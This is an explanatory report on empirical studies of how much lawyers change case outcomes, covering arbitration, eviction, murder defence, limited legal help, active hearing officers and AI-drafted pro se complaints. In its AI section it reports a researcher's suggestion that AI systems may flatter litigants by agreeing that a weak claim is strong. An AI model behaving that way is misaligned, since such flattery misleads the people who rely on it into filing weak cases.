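If opposing lawyers cancel out each other's effect, both sides could save money by not hiring them, but a side that gives up its lawyer first risks being at a disadvantage. Ashenfelter and colleagues estimate that a permanent 1% raise for one police officer was worth $2,000 to $3,000 in total. In the system's first six years, the two sides' offers differed by an average of two to three percentage points. For a force of 20 officers, raising the chance of winning by 25 percentage points would have been worth roughly $20,000 to $45,000, compared with legal fees of about $5,000 for a union and up to $15,000 for an employer.

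If having the only lawyer shifts the expected award by $30,000 and each lawyer costs $10,000, a side that hires a lawyer when the other doesn't gains $20,000 after the fee, and the other side loses $30,000. If both hire, the expected award is the same as with no lawyers, but each side has spent $10,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by hiring whatever the other does, so both hire and end up worse off than if neither had.

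The Pittsburgh claims don't quite fit this pattern. If the plaintiff's lawyer takes a third of the award, a plaintiff with a lawyer keeps about 55% of the claim against a defendant without one, less than the 60% a plaintiff gets when neither side has a lawyer. Against a defendant with a lawyer, a plaintiff keeps 43% with a lawyer, after the same fee, and 24% without one. A plaintiff who expected the defendant to have no lawyer would have no financial reason to hire one, so the main reason to have a lawyer in Pittsburgh was protection in case the other side had one.

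In New Jersey, lawyer use rose over time. Both sides had lawyers in 30% of cases in 1978, compared with 67% from 1990 to 1995. Unions initially used lawyers much more often than employers, but by the end each side used them in about 90% of cases. Employers hired a lawyer in 57% of their first arbitrations and 68% of their fifth or later ones, which suggests that some learned from experience. Across the 18 years, a 10-point rise in employers' use of lawyers relative to unions' went with a 4.7-point rise in the share of cases employers won.

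At first, lawyers may have done more than cancel each other out. From 1978 to 1983, the two offers were about 0.6 percentage points closer when the employer had a lawyer. Ashenfelter and colleagues think those lawyers persuaded overconfident employers to make more realistic offers, but they found no such effect later. They also think results are probably less erratic when both sides have lawyers, which the average win rate wouldn't show. Some unions and employers have avoided the dilemma by agreeing to use "expedited arbitration", which usually bans lawyers on both sides, for certain grievances.

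### A simple model of a contest

A short formula shows how a gap in advocacy could outweigh the merits of a case. Let q be the merit of one party's case, meaning the chance that it wins when both sides argue equally well. Let a be the strength of its advocacy and b the strength of its opponent's. Then:

chance of winning = qa ÷ (qa + (1 − q)b)

A party with a fairly good case (q = 0.7) wins with probability 0.70 if the advocacy is equal. If the opponent's advocacy is three times as strong, this falls to 0.44, and the party with the better case is more likely to lose. A tenfold disadvantage reduces it to 0.19. These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate, because there is no accepted scale for measuring advocacy and this is only one of many ways to combine it with merit.

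The formula assumes that only the ratio of a to b matters, so two novices produce the same 0.70 as two leading lawyers. It is easier to compare the formula with the data using odds. A party with q = 0.7 has odds of 7 to 3 in an equal contest, and an opponent three times as strong changes them to 7 to 9. If hiring a lawyer always multiplies a side's odds by the same amount, the results of cases with no lawyers and cases with one should predict the results of cases with two.

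In New Jersey, having the only lawyer multiplied an employer's odds of winning by 3.5, and facing a union that had the only lawyer divided them by 3.0. Applying both factors gives employers a 45% chance of winning, which matches their actual rate. For both the union firings and the California custody cases, the formula predicts 66%, and the actual figure is 65%. The formula fails in Pittsburgh, where it predicts 49% and plaintiffs got 65%, but it doesn't strictly apply there because the 65% is a share of the money claimed rather than a chance of winning.

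This fit suggests that a lawyer improved a side's odds by about as much against another lawyer as against no lawyer. Two opposing lawyers' effects cancel out only if the lawyers are also equally effective, as they nearly were in New Jersey. In the firing cases, however, the union's lawyer multiplied the union's odds by 2.3, while the employer's lawyer divided them by only 1.6. In the custody cases, a father's lawyer made more difference than a mother's.

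The formula also leaves out cases that people lose even when no one opposes them. If b is zero, any advocacy guarantees a win, but in the Philadelphia divorce trial most people without lawyers failed even though few spouses fought them. The model is more useful for disputes in which both sides argue before a decision-maker. The largest gap in the data it fits is between a side with a lawyer and a side without one.

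### Which cases end up with two lawyers

The similarity between cases with two lawyers and cases with none could be partly accidental, because people who expect a fight are more likely to hire lawyers. For example, suppose lawyers have no effect, and mothers get custody in 80% of cases when the father doesn't want it and 50% when he does. If fathers want custody in a fifth of the cases without lawyers and four fifths of those with two, mothers will get custody in 74% of the first group and 56% of the second. That difference comes entirely from how often fathers want custody. Similarly, having two lawyers could have a real effect that happens to offset the difference between the cases, leaving both groups with the same results.

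This is a serious problem for the California custody figures. Nearly every mother in that study wanted physical custody, but it isn't clear how many fathers did. Ashenfelter and colleagues point out that hiring a lawyer may be a sign that a father wants custody, in which case the table overstates how much his lawyer helped. It might also explain why a father's lawyer seems to matter more than a mother's. Fortson and Payne's adjustment for what each parent first asked for addresses part of this problem, but parents who make the same request can differ greatly in how much they want it.

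Selection also affects the cases with only one lawyer. A parent who sees that the other has hired a lawyer can hire one too, and those who don't may be unable to afford one or may have little hope of winning. The New Jersey unions and employers could respond in the same way, because they met at several hearings over months. Lawyers may turn down weak cases as well. Ashenfelter and colleagues consider this less of a problem for pay disputes than for disputes over firings or custody, which depend largely on past events. A lawyer with a weak pay case can improve it by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer.

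Settlements could also hide the effect of lawyers. If unions and towns settled whenever they could predict the winner, only close cases would reach an arbitrator, and win rates would be similar whichever sides had lawyers, even if lawyers were very effective. In New Jersey, however, employers won 71% of cases when only they had a lawyer and 19% when only the union did, so the parties evidently hadn't fully allowed for lawyers when deciding whether to settle and what to offer. Settlement could still have brought the win rates for cases with no lawyers and cases with two lawyers closer together, since neither side had an obvious advantage in those cases.

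The advantage of being the only side with a lawyer is therefore better established than the claim that two lawyers cancel each other out. The advantage appears in all of these comparisons except Kernic's, which didn't test it, and some of the randomized tenant trials found large benefits from giving a lawyer to the side without one. The evidence that two lawyers cancel each other out comes from cases in which people's own choices determined who had a lawyer. A lottery could offer lawyers to both sides at random, but people who lost the lottery could still hire one after seeing that their opponent had a lawyer.

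## Repeat litigants, money and better lawyers

A landlord with 500 apartments and a tenant with one lease may both have lawyers and still be badly matched. The landlord has probably been to court hundreds of times and has little to lose in this case. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the law professor Marc Galanter argued that litigants like this landlord have an advantage that doesn't depend only on having the better lawyer. Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, describe the essay as perhaps the most influential ever published on law and society, though Galanter called it speculative.

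### Galanter's argument

Galanter divides litigants into "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, and repeat players. A divorcing spouse or someone injured in a car crash is usually a one-shotter, while an insurer or a finance company is a repeat player. Many litigants fall in between. A pure repeat player expects many similar cases, has little at stake in any one of them, and has enough money to pursue its long-term interests. A destitute alcoholic whom the police keep arresting is constantly in court but doesn't fit this description, because someone in that position has no resources to plan with.

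A large landlord's advantages start before any dispute. It writes the lease, sets the security deposit and keeps the records that a judge may later read. When a tenant falls behind on rent, the landlord already has a lawyer and a set of forms, so each extra case costs little. In *A Tale of Two Landlords*, Ryan (2025) found that larger landlords are less sensitive to the costs of eviction cases. Smaller ones usually resolve the dispute before a final judgment.

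Repeat players also get to know the people who run the court. Galanter quotes an account of a small claims court whose clerk scheduled cases so that one or two big creditors appeared each day. This evened out the clerk's work and saved the creditors trips, but the clerk came to know them and tended to believe their version of events over a stranger's. Fleming-Klink, McCabe and Rosen (2023) describe how landlords and their lawyers similarly benefit from knowing the people in eviction court.

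In negotiations, a repeat player has a reputation to protect, which makes its threats more believable. It can also take risks that a one-shotter can't. Suppose a driver has a $20,000 injury claim and an even chance of winning at trial. The claim is worth $10,000 on average, but a driver who can't risk getting nothing may accept $6,000. An insurer facing 100 such claims can risk losing any one of them. If it settles them all for $6,000 each, it saves about $400,000 compared with going to trial and losing half.

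Repeat players can also influence the law by lobbying legislators and choosing which of their cases lead to precedents. For example, suppose a debt buyer has 1,000 pending suits for $3,000 each, and one defendant's lawyer argues that the company's spreadsheet doesn't prove the debt. If an appeals court agreed, the company might lose a tenth of what it expects from the other suits, or about $300,000. A 5% chance of that ruling has an expected cost of $15,000, while dropping this suit costs only $3,000, so the company should drop it. The appeals court then won't hear the argument until someone with a weaker case makes it. Galanter expected precedents to favor repeat players for this reason.

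In his view, most of these advantages come from the party's position, so better lawyers alone would not remove them. A tenant with an excellent lawyer has still signed the landlord's lease and still needs somewhere to live next month. Even a lawyer who has handled hundreds of evictions owes full loyalty to each client, and can't sacrifice one tenant's home to get a better rule for later tenants. A landlord can give up one of its own cases to get a better rule for the others.

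Galanter also noted exceptions. A one-shotter with money can fight as hard as possible without worrying about future dealings with the opponent. Large organizations don't always act in their own interest, because they act through employees. An insurer may take a large claim to trial when settling would be cheaper, because approving a big settlement could damage an employee's career.

### Who wins on appeal

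One way to test the argument is to compare how often different kinds of parties win. Galanter cites figures from Scigliano's 1971 study of the U.S. Supreme Court, where the federal government is the most frequent litigant. About two thirds of all parties who appealed there won, so the parties on the other side won only about a third of the time. The government won about 70% of the appeals it brought, hardly better than other appellants. But when its opponents appealed, it won 56% of the time in 1964–66, compared with the usual third.

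Such figures are hard to interpret because stronger parties can choose stronger cases. The Solicitor General, who decides which cases the government takes to the Supreme Court, approved an appeal in only a tenth of the defeats the government could have appealed, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The opponents probably brought more weak appeals, which would raise the government's win rate even if its lawyers were ordinary. Scigliano also thought the government tended to agree with the Court on legal doctrine, an advantage unrelated to being a repeat player.

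Case selection makes raw win rates almost useless for judging whether courts treat equally good cases differently. But Galanter counted the ability to choose cases as one of the repeat player's advantages, so adjusting for it would remove part of what he wanted to explain. Selectivity may even have helped the government in the cases it did bring. Scigliano thought the justices trusted the Solicitor General partly for sparing them a flood of appeals.

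Experience is also hard to separate from money. *To Have and Have Not*, a study of historical court records that include litigants' wealth, found that repeat players tended to be richer. *A Classic at 25*, a later review of Galanter's essay, argues that success in court explains relatively little of why the "haves" do so well in social life.

### High-volume plaintiffs

Using records from 2004 to 2020, Daniel Wilf-Townsend found in *Assembly-Line Plaintiffs* that the ten largest private filers in many state court systems brought between a fifth and a third of all civil cases. They won the overwhelming majority of these cases, which defendants rarely contested. *Decreasing Supply to the Assembly Line of Debt Collection Litigation* (2022), a response to his article, points out that debt suits, defaults and defendants without lawyers have been common since the country's early years.

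These win rates are weak evidence that experience helps a party win a contested case. Most debt defendants default, and a creditor suing for the first time would also beat someone who never answered. Scale probably matters more to the decision to sue. A business owed $800 by one customer might spend more than that on a lawyer, but a company that files thousands of nearly identical complaints can profit from each.

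### Lawyers who specialize in evictions

In eviction cases, the lawyer is often more of a repeat player than the landlord. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure Organizes Eviction*, analyzed 755,004 Philadelphia landlord-tenant cases filed from 1969 to 2022. Between 1983 and 2022, the ten busiest lawyers for landlords handled an average of 82% of each year's cases in which the landlord had a lawyer. The ten landlords with the most cases accounted for only about 21% of those cases. In 2022, the ten busiest lawyers worked for an average of 343 landlords each. A landlord with a single house can therefore gain some of a repeat player's advantages, such as tested forms and familiarity with the judges, by hiring one of these lawyers.

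Aizman and Huntley (2025), in *Shadow players of the eviction crisis*, compared busy and less busy landlords' lawyers in Massachusetts. Pish (2026) summarizes the results in *Professional Landlord Attorneys Result in Higher Costs for Tenants and More Evictions*. The study identified 2,373 lawyers in eviction cases filed between December 2019 and September 2022, and 1,683 of them mainly represented landlords. A clustering algorithm sorted the lawyers into four groups by how active they were in eviction court. The study calls the busiest group "professionals", a label based on case volume rather than training or skill. The six lawyers in this group had handled 10,254 cases, or about 1,709 each, while the 20 busiest tenants' lawyers averaged 51.

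The professionals' cases ended sooner than those of other landlords' lawyers, by 10 days for dismissals, 25 days for default judgments, and about two months for agreements and other court judgments. The professionals also won more money, averaging nearly three months of back rent compared with two months for the next busiest group. More of their cases led to an execution, the court order that lets a landlord have the tenant removed.

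Some of this may reflect expertise, but the 25 days saved on default judgments can't come from better arguments, because the tenant wasn't there to argue. Prompt paperwork is a more likely explanation. Faster cases leave tenants less time to find a lawyer or another home.

The landlords also differed, with companies and other institutions making up 93% of the professionals' clients and 38% of the least active lawyers' clients. A company with a standard lease and computerized rent records might bring simpler cases whoever represented it, and the extra month of back rent may only mean that its tenants owed more when it sued. The study period includes the pandemic, so case lengths could differ partly because the groups filed at different times. Aizman and Huntley conclude that the professionals act in class solidarity with landlords, but court records are weaker evidence of lawyers' motives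 than of their actions.

Papamichalis and Ruane dealt with part of this problem by comparing cases brought by the same landlord. They defined specialists as lawyers in the top tenth by number of cases the year before. Cases handled by specialists for the landlord were 4.7 percentage points less likely to end in an agreement, but there was no stable effect on defaults. Officers served the final eviction papers 2.1 points more often in these cases, but that estimate became too imprecise to distinguish from zero when the comparison was limited to the same landlord and property.

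Specialists weren't harsher in every way. Their agreements were about 8 percentage points less likely to include language that would trigger a lockout, and fees and costs made up a slightly smaller share of the money awarded. The Philadelphia results suggest that some of the difference in Massachusetts came from the clients, but they don't refute the Massachusetts results, because the two studies define busy lawyers differently and cover different courts. Even comparisons within one landlord's cases have a weakness, because landlords' filings and default rates were already changing before they first hired a specialist.

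### Philadelphia's murder defendants

*How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012), a study of Philadelphia murder cases, comes much closer to random assignment. It used a rule that the city's courts adopted in April 1993. A clerk listed murder defendants who couldn't afford a lawyer and assigned every fifth one to the public defender's office. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. All the defendants had a lawyer, and their position on the list, rather than the strength of their cases, determined which kind they were first assigned.

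The public defenders had far more resources. They worked in teams of two on fixed salaries, with help from investigators and, when needed, specialists such as social workers. A private lawyer was paid a flat $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial or $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus up to $400 per day in court.

The study covered 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. Some changed lawyers, often because the public defender's office had a conflict of interest. By formal arraignment, 59.2% of those assigned to the office had a public defender, compared with 15.5% of the others, a difference of 0.437 as a proportion. The effect of having a public defender on life sentences, calculated as in the tenant trials, is 6.7 ÷ 0.437, or about 15 percentage points. The estimates in the last column also adjust for the charges, prior record and other characteristics.

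| Outcome | Assigned a private lawyer | Assigned a public defender | Estimated effect of having a public defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% | −4 points, possibly chance |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% | −11 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% | −16 points |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 9.8 years | −2.6 years |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 38.4% | +21 points |

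Anderson and Heaton estimate that public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19%, life sentences by 62% and prison time by 24%. The effect on convictions is the least certain. It is 11 percentage points with the adjustments, which isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, and only 5 points without them, which could be due to chance. The other two effects hardly change with the adjustments. If we take the 11-point estimate at face value, having a public defender divided the odds of a murder conviction by about 1.6, while having the only lawyer in a New Jersey pay dispute changed the odds by a factor of three or more.

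The public defenders seem to have helped mainly by persuading clients to plead guilty to lesser charges. Private lawyers took more cases to trial, but their clients were convicted of something about as often and lost the benefit of a plea bargain. Anderson and Heaton interviewed 20 judges and lawyers to find out why. Many blamed the way private lawyers were paid. They received a flat fee however much they prepared, but earned more for each day of trial. Advising a frightened young defendant to accept years in prison also requires trust, which takes time to build, though one private lawyer thought time with the client was "highly overrated". Private lawyers also relied on judges for future appointments, and some interviewees believed judges preferred lawyers who kept cases moving.

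The result therefore reflects money, staff and incentives as well as individual skill. A study by Abrams and Yoon, which Anderson and Heaton discuss, comes closer to measuring the effect of the individual lawyer. It used the random assignment of cases among public defenders in Clark County, Nevada, and found that each extra year of a lawyer's experience was associated with a 1.7% shorter sentence.

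The Philadelphia study also shows how selection can hide an effect. Anderson and Heaton analyzed the same cases with ordinary regression, which adjusts only for recorded differences. In that analysis, public defenders appeared to reduce life sentences by 5 points rather than 16, and they did not appear to reduce murder convictions at all. Comparisons like the one in Massachusetts could therefore overstate or understate an effect.

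A murder case is an imperfect guide to an eviction or debt case. A murder defendant can't lose by ignoring a summons, as a tenant or debtor can. The state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so a defense lawyer can win by finding weaknesses in the prosecution's evidence. In most civil cases, the plaintiff only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. Murder defendants can often bargain for a lesser charge even when they are plainly guilty of something, whereas a tenant who owes rent and has no money may have little to offer.

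Philadelphia's fees were also unusually low. In federal criminal cases, where appointed private lawyers are paid by the hour, Anderson and Heaton cite an estimate that public defenders reduced sentences by 16%, about half the 31% reduction in average sentence length they found in Philadelphia. The gap between two ordinary civil lawyers may matter even less. Only the defense lawyer varied in the Philadelphia study, so it can't show whether equal improvements on both sides would cancel out.

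## Partial help, active judges and AI drafting as substitutes for a lawyer

Most tenants and debtors can't get even a poorly paid lawyer like those who represented many of Philadelphia's murder defendants. *In Pursuit of Justice?* (Steinberg, 2011) cites a count of one legal-aid lawyer for every 6,861 people eligible for free help, compared with one private lawyer for every 525 people in the general population. Courts and legal-aid groups have therefore looked for cheaper ways to get some of a lawyer's work done, including limited assistance and judges who take over the questioning. Since late 2022, litigants have also been able to ask an AI system to write their court papers.

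### Help with the first document

Supporters of limited assistance often argue that some help from a lawyer is better than none, as a working group of legal experts concluded in 1999. The Massachusetts trials couldn't test this, because they compared limited assistance with full representation rather than with no help. Steinberg compared it with no help in San Mateo County, California, where the local legal-aid society helped tenants draft an answer. About half of these tenants also had a lawyer's help negotiating with the landlord at one settlement conference. Otherwise, the tenants handled their cases alone.

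Steinberg reviewed all 474 evictions that landlords filed in the county between May 19 and August 7, 2009, according to a Dorf on Law blog post about the study, *Isn't a Little Legal Assistance Better Than None At All?* (2014). She compared 96 tenants who had limited assistance with 305 who had none. Another 20 had full representation from a Stanford University clinic where Steinberg worked.

The help made a clear difference at the start of the case. Steinberg found that assisted tenants lost by default less often and were far more likely to raise a defense the law recognizes. But they kept their homes no more often than tenants without help, got no more time to move out if they had to leave, and paid their landlords no less. Help at the settlement conference didn't improve these results, and neither did raising a valid defense.

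This is less strange than it sounds, because a defense in an answer is only a claim. A tenant who checks the box for a broken heater still has to bring photographs or an inspection report to court and respond when the landlord's lawyer says that nobody reported the problem. Dorf on Law compares limited assistance to building a tenth of a mile of bridge over a river a mile wide.

The California courts may be another reason. In the later California trial, even full representation had no detectable effect on whether landlords got the property back, so it might not have saved these tenants' homes either. Steinberg also warns of selection bias, because tenants who couldn't see an obvious defense may have been more likely to ask for help. The lawyers could then have improved these tenants' results without making them better than everyone else's. With groups of 96 and 305, the margin of error on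 keeping the home would be roughly 10 percentage points, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

### Telling tenants how the court works

Some cases depend on a single document. In the summer of 2021, a federal moratorium blocked many evictions for unpaid rent, but to be protected, a New Orleans tenant had to know about it, come to court and give the judge a signed declaration of financial hardship.

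A local housing group, Jane Place Neighborhood Sustainability Initiative, sent someone to the courthouse each weekday to copy down the new eviction filings. Its staff and volunteers then tried to reach the tenants by knocking on doors, telephoning or mailing a postcard. They explained the process, told people where to find legal aid and rent money, and gave out a comic book called *Help! I'm Being Evicted!*

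*Eviction Court Outcomes and Access to Procedural Knowledge* (Golio, Daniels and colleagues, 2022) followed 267 cases that reached a hearing. A volunteer group had contacted 217 of the tenants and missed the other 50, apparently because it was short-staffed on some days. Judges ordered evictions for 30% of the contacted tenants and 46% of the others. After adjustment for who had a lawyer, whether the tenant came to court, which judge presided and why the landlord sued, the gap was 13 percentage points. The margin of error was about 12 points, so the true effect could plausibly range from about 1 point to 25.

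Unlike the Boston mailings to debtors, the contact didn't bring more people to court. Attendance was 53% among contacted tenants and 54% among the rest. If the contact worked, it must have changed what tenants did in court or how they dealt with the landlord. The hardship declaration could explain such a change, but cases over unpaid rent, the ones it covered, didn't turn out clearly better for tenants than other cases.

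Tenants who avoided an eviction order didn't always get to stay, either. In 67 of the 80 cases that ended in an agreement approved by the judge, the tenant still had to move. Nearly all of those 67 got more than the usual 24 hours to leave, and the eviction stayed off their records if they left on time. Yolo County's lawyers bargained for similar terms, so a comic book and a phone call may achieve some of what lawyers do at a fraction of the cost.

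That conclusion needs a better study. Three of the five authors belonged to the housing group whose work they were evaluating. Phone conversations seemed to help most, with a gap of 25 points, but only about a third of the filings included a phone number. Landlords may also have already been on better terms with the tenants whose working numbers they had.

### Hearing officers who ask the questions

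In New Orleans, the judge hearing the case appeared to matter more than whether anyone had contacted the tenant. After the same adjustments, two of the four judges were 20 and 22 percentage points less likely than a third judge to order an eviction. Golio and colleagues didn't examine what those judges did differently. But if a judge can make that much difference, a court might help people without lawyers by changing how its judges work.

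Massachusetts already does this for unemployment benefits. When a worker claims benefits, a state claims adjuster contacts the worker and the former employer, collects documents and makes a first decision. The loser can then appeal, but the appeal is really a short new trial before a hearing officer. The officer first goes through the documents on file, then questions each witness before either side does. The officer lets people tell their story in their own words and generally accepts any document that looks genuine. The parties can still cross-examine each other.

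*Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) tested whether representation helps workers in these hearings. The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, which law students run under experienced lawyers' supervision, had more requests than it could handle. Between 2008 and 2010, a lottery decided which of 207 callers it would offer to represent. The rest got the phone numbers of other organizations.

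| | Offered representation (78) | Not offered (129) |
|---|---|---|
| Won the hearing | 76% | 72% |
| Average days from interview to decision | 53.1 | 37.3 |
| Won, among workers the state had first refused | 70% | 65% |
| Average days, among those workers | 45.9 | 37.6 |

The offer had no statistically detectable effect on the chance of winning. The simplest estimate is an increase of about 5 percentage points, with a 95% range from 6 points worse to 16 points better. But the offer clearly slowed the cases, by about 40%, because the students needed time to investigate and prepare.

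The two-week delay matters because these benefits support people while they look for work, and under federal rules, states are expected to decide 60% of such appeals within 30 days. Workers who win get back pay, so they don't lose money overall, but they go without income for longer. Roughly a third of the bureau's clients were workers whom the state had wrongly refused and who would later win. Greiner and Pattanayak conclude that, in purely financial terms, the people who called might have been better off without the offer.

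### What the unemployment trial can show

One possible reason for the result is that the hearing officers were already doing much of a lawyer's job. If an official has collected the documents and asks the important questions, a worker doesn't need to know what to ask. Greiner and Pattanayak consider this plausible, and also suggest that the issues may have been simple enough for most people to explain. However, every worker in the trial had the same kind of hearing, so it can't show what would have happened before a judge who left the parties to present their own cases. In similar hearings in Washington, D.C., Shanahan and colleagues found that workers with representatives generally did better, though the representatives weren't randomly assigned.

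Greiner and Pattanayak lean toward a different explanation, that the bureau attracted people who didn't need its help. Workers who appealed and didn't receive an offer from the bureau won 65% of the time, compared with 47% for appealing workers statewide. The comparison is rough, because the statewide figure covers other offices and other kinds of dispute. Still, someone who finds a legal-aid number, calls it and sits through an interview may also be good at finding documents and telling a clear story. If so, representation might help the workers who never called much more.

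Critics have focused on the comparison group, because probably about 39% of the people who didn't get an offer found a representative elsewhere. More than 90% of those with an offer had a representative. Greiner and Pattanayak reply that the difference in representation was large enough for the trial to detect the delay, so it should also have been large enough to detect a large effect on winning.

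That reply is only partly convincing. Using the division explained earlier, a 5-point effect from the offer implies an effect of about 9 points from having a representative (4.7 ÷ 0.51), with a 95% range of roughly −12 to +31. Having a representative could therefore have raised a worker's chance of winning by a quarter without the effect showing up in the simplest analysis. A model that also uses the workers' background characteristics narrows the range for the offer to between −6 and +9 points, which makes such a large effect less likely. But when the researchers themselves estimated the effect of having a representative, they got a range of −14 to +23, which they call "so wide as to be useless".

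Bob Sable, in a published response, questioned the assumption that people who found help elsewhere were unusually determined. He said students at the bureau had sometimes given another legal-aid office the names of people who lost the lottery, and that office then called them. If those people had made no special effort, comparing everyone who had a representative with everyone who didn't might be informative. Greiner and Pattanayak answered that the students chose which names to pass on and may have picked the most sympathetic cases, which would introduce a different selection bias.

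### Procedural safeguards in place of a lawyer

In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), decided a year before the trial was published, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that good procedures can sometimes substitute for a lawyer. A South Carolina judge had sentenced Michael Turner to a year in jail for owing about $5,700 in child support, without deciding whether he could pay. Neither Turner nor the child's mother had a lawyer at the hearing. The Court held, 5–4, that the state didn't automatically have to provide Turner with a lawyer, as long as it had other ways to determine accurately whether he could pay.

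The Court said a trial court could provide enough protection by, for example, telling the parent that ability to pay is the central issue, using a form to collect the relevant financial information, letting the parent respond to questions about it at the hearing, and making an explicit finding on whether the parent can pay. Turner had received neither a lawyer nor anything like these safeguards, so the Court threw out the order against him. It also worried that giving a lawyer only to the parent who owes money would put the other parent at a disadvantage. It left open what should happen when the money is owed to the government, which is likely to have a lawyer.

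These safeguards suit a case with one decisive question. A form can cover wages and savings because everyone knows in advance that they matter. It is harder to write a form for an eviction case whose outcome may depend on a defective notice, a repair request or a payment that the landlord forgot to record.

They also depend on judges being willing to use them. *Judges in Lawyerless Courts* (2022), by Carpenter, Shanahan, Steinberg and Mark, reports on protection-order hearings in three jurisdictions, where most people had no lawyer. Reformers had been urging judges to explain the process and help people present their evidence, but the judges mostly kept tight control over what people could present and explained little. A Massachusetts hearing officer has a file of documents and an established routine for questioning witnesses, whereas a judge in an ordinary court may have neither and may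 also have many other cases to hear that morning. The protection-order study describes what judges did, so it can't show how much more accurate their decisions would have been if they had helped more.

### Self-represented litigants with AI

AI drafting requires nothing from the judge and costs the litigant little or nothing. Its arrival coincided with a sharp rise in the number of people suing without a lawyer in federal court. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11% of new cases had at least one self-represented party. By the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8%, and the number of such cases had risen from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson) reports nearly the same rise in about 2.8 million filings, from 11.3% before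 the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 16.9% after it. The share reached 22.3% in the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year.

Everyone got access to these tools at the same time, so there is no comparison group, and neither study claims to prove that AI caused the increase. The pattern is consistent with that explanation, though. Shah and Levy found that growth was concentrated in fields where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, such as civil rights and foreclosure, with very little in fields that need sustained expertise, such as patents. In all but six states, the 2025 figure was higher than in any year before the change.

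Both studies also looked for AI writing in the complaints. Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through a commercial detector made by Pangram Labs. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human writing for AI. The share flagged then rose each year, from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers, and the public archive it came from contains too few by people without lawyers, so these figures don't show what share of self-represented plaintiffs use AI.

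Cohen-Sasson studied only self-represented plaintiffs, using 12,842 complaints from civil rights and a group of other statutory cases. The study scored each complaint on three features common in AI writing rather than using a commercial detector. The features were sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary, and frequent use of words that AI systems favor. Some people write like this without help, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of complaints that scored as high before ChatGPT. After that adjustment, about 14% of later complaints showed signs of AI drafting, excluding those written on standard court forms. Neither method would detect AI use by someone who asked an AI system for advice and then wrote the complaint alone.

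The AI-flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 in other recent complaints. But the people who filed them didn't win more often.

| | Shah and Levy | Cohen-Sasson |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Self-represented cases before and after AI tools became common | Recent complaints with and without signs of AI drafting |
| Cases counted | Those that ended within 180 days | Those that had ended by the time of the study |
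| Dismissed by the court | About 60% before, 63% after | 61.1% with signs of AI, 53.6% without |
| Won | Under 1% in both periods | 6.4% with signs of AI, 8.4% without |

The win rates differ so much because Shah and Levy count wins as a share of all cases that ended, however they ended, while Cohen-Sasson counts them as a share of only the cases with a judgment for one side. Of the AI-flagged cases, 47 had such a judgment, and the plaintiff won three. These are far too few cases to tell whether AI drafting helped or hurt.

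### Why the studies differ on dismissals

Shah and Levy conclude that the quality of self-represented cases has hardly changed, while Cohen-Sasson reports that courts dismiss AI-flagged complaints significantly more often. Both findings can be true. If one complaint in seven shows signs of AI and those complaints are 7.5 percentage points more likely to be dismissed, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one percentage point, which would be hard to detect in a before-and-after comparison of all cases.

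The 7.5-point gap may also be too large because many recent cases are still pending, as Cohen-Sasson acknowledges. Suppose half of all cases are dismissed after six months and the other half settle after 18 months. Dismissals would then make up half of the finished cases among those filed two years before the data end, but all of the finished cases among those filed one year before. AI drafting became more common each year, so the flagged complaints are newer on average, and their finished cases will include more quick dismissals even if AI makes no difference. Shah and Levy avoid this problem by tracking every case for the same 180 days, but they miss any outcome that takes longer.

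Even if the gap is real, it would not prove that AI made anyone's complaint worse. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI systems may produce fluent text full of citations without the specific facts that federal judges require. They may also encourage people by agreeing that a weak claim is strong. Or they may let people file cases they would previously have given up on, some of them weak. If so, a plaintiff with a 5% chance of getting something has gained by filing, even though the average success rate falls. According to Shah and Levy, the number of self-represented cases settling within 180 days rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter, mostly because there were more cases.

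Opponents can use the same tools. Shah and Levy counted docket entries (the filings, orders and other events that a court records) in the first 180 days of each case. By mid-2025 the average had risen by 38% in self-represented cases and by 23% in cases where both sides had lawyers. AI may therefore increase paperwork on both sides without narrowing the gap between them much. These figures, like the outcomes, come from cases filed by mid-2025, so they don't cover the more capable models released since.

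The growth also came almost entirely from self-represented plaintiffs, whose yearly number about doubled, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. The tenants and debtors who lose by default are defendants, mostly in state courts, and neither study tested whether AI gets more of them to respond. An AI system could probably explain a summons better than the papers that confused Gordley's college graduates, but only if the defendant opens the envelope and asks.

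### Which tasks remain undone

| Task | Limited assistance | Active judge or hearing officer | AI drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting or answering a case | Fewer defaults in San Mateo | Helps only people who appear | More people sue; effect on defendants unknown |
| Identifying legal grounds | Far more valid defenses | Possible, if the judge asks about them | More citations, no sign of more wins |
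| Gathering and presenting evidence | Left to the litigant | Much of it, if officials collect documents and question witnesses | Left to the litigant |
| Negotiating | No measurable gain from one conference | Mostly outside the judge's view | Not tested |

Limited assistance and AI drafting help with mostly the same tasks, so adding AI to a clinic that already drafts answers may save lawyers' time without changing who wins. Active judging addresses different tasks, and it could help a tenant more if the tenant's answer already names the right defense, because the judge would know to ask about the heater, the notice or the missing payment. None of these studies tested active judging combined with drafting help.

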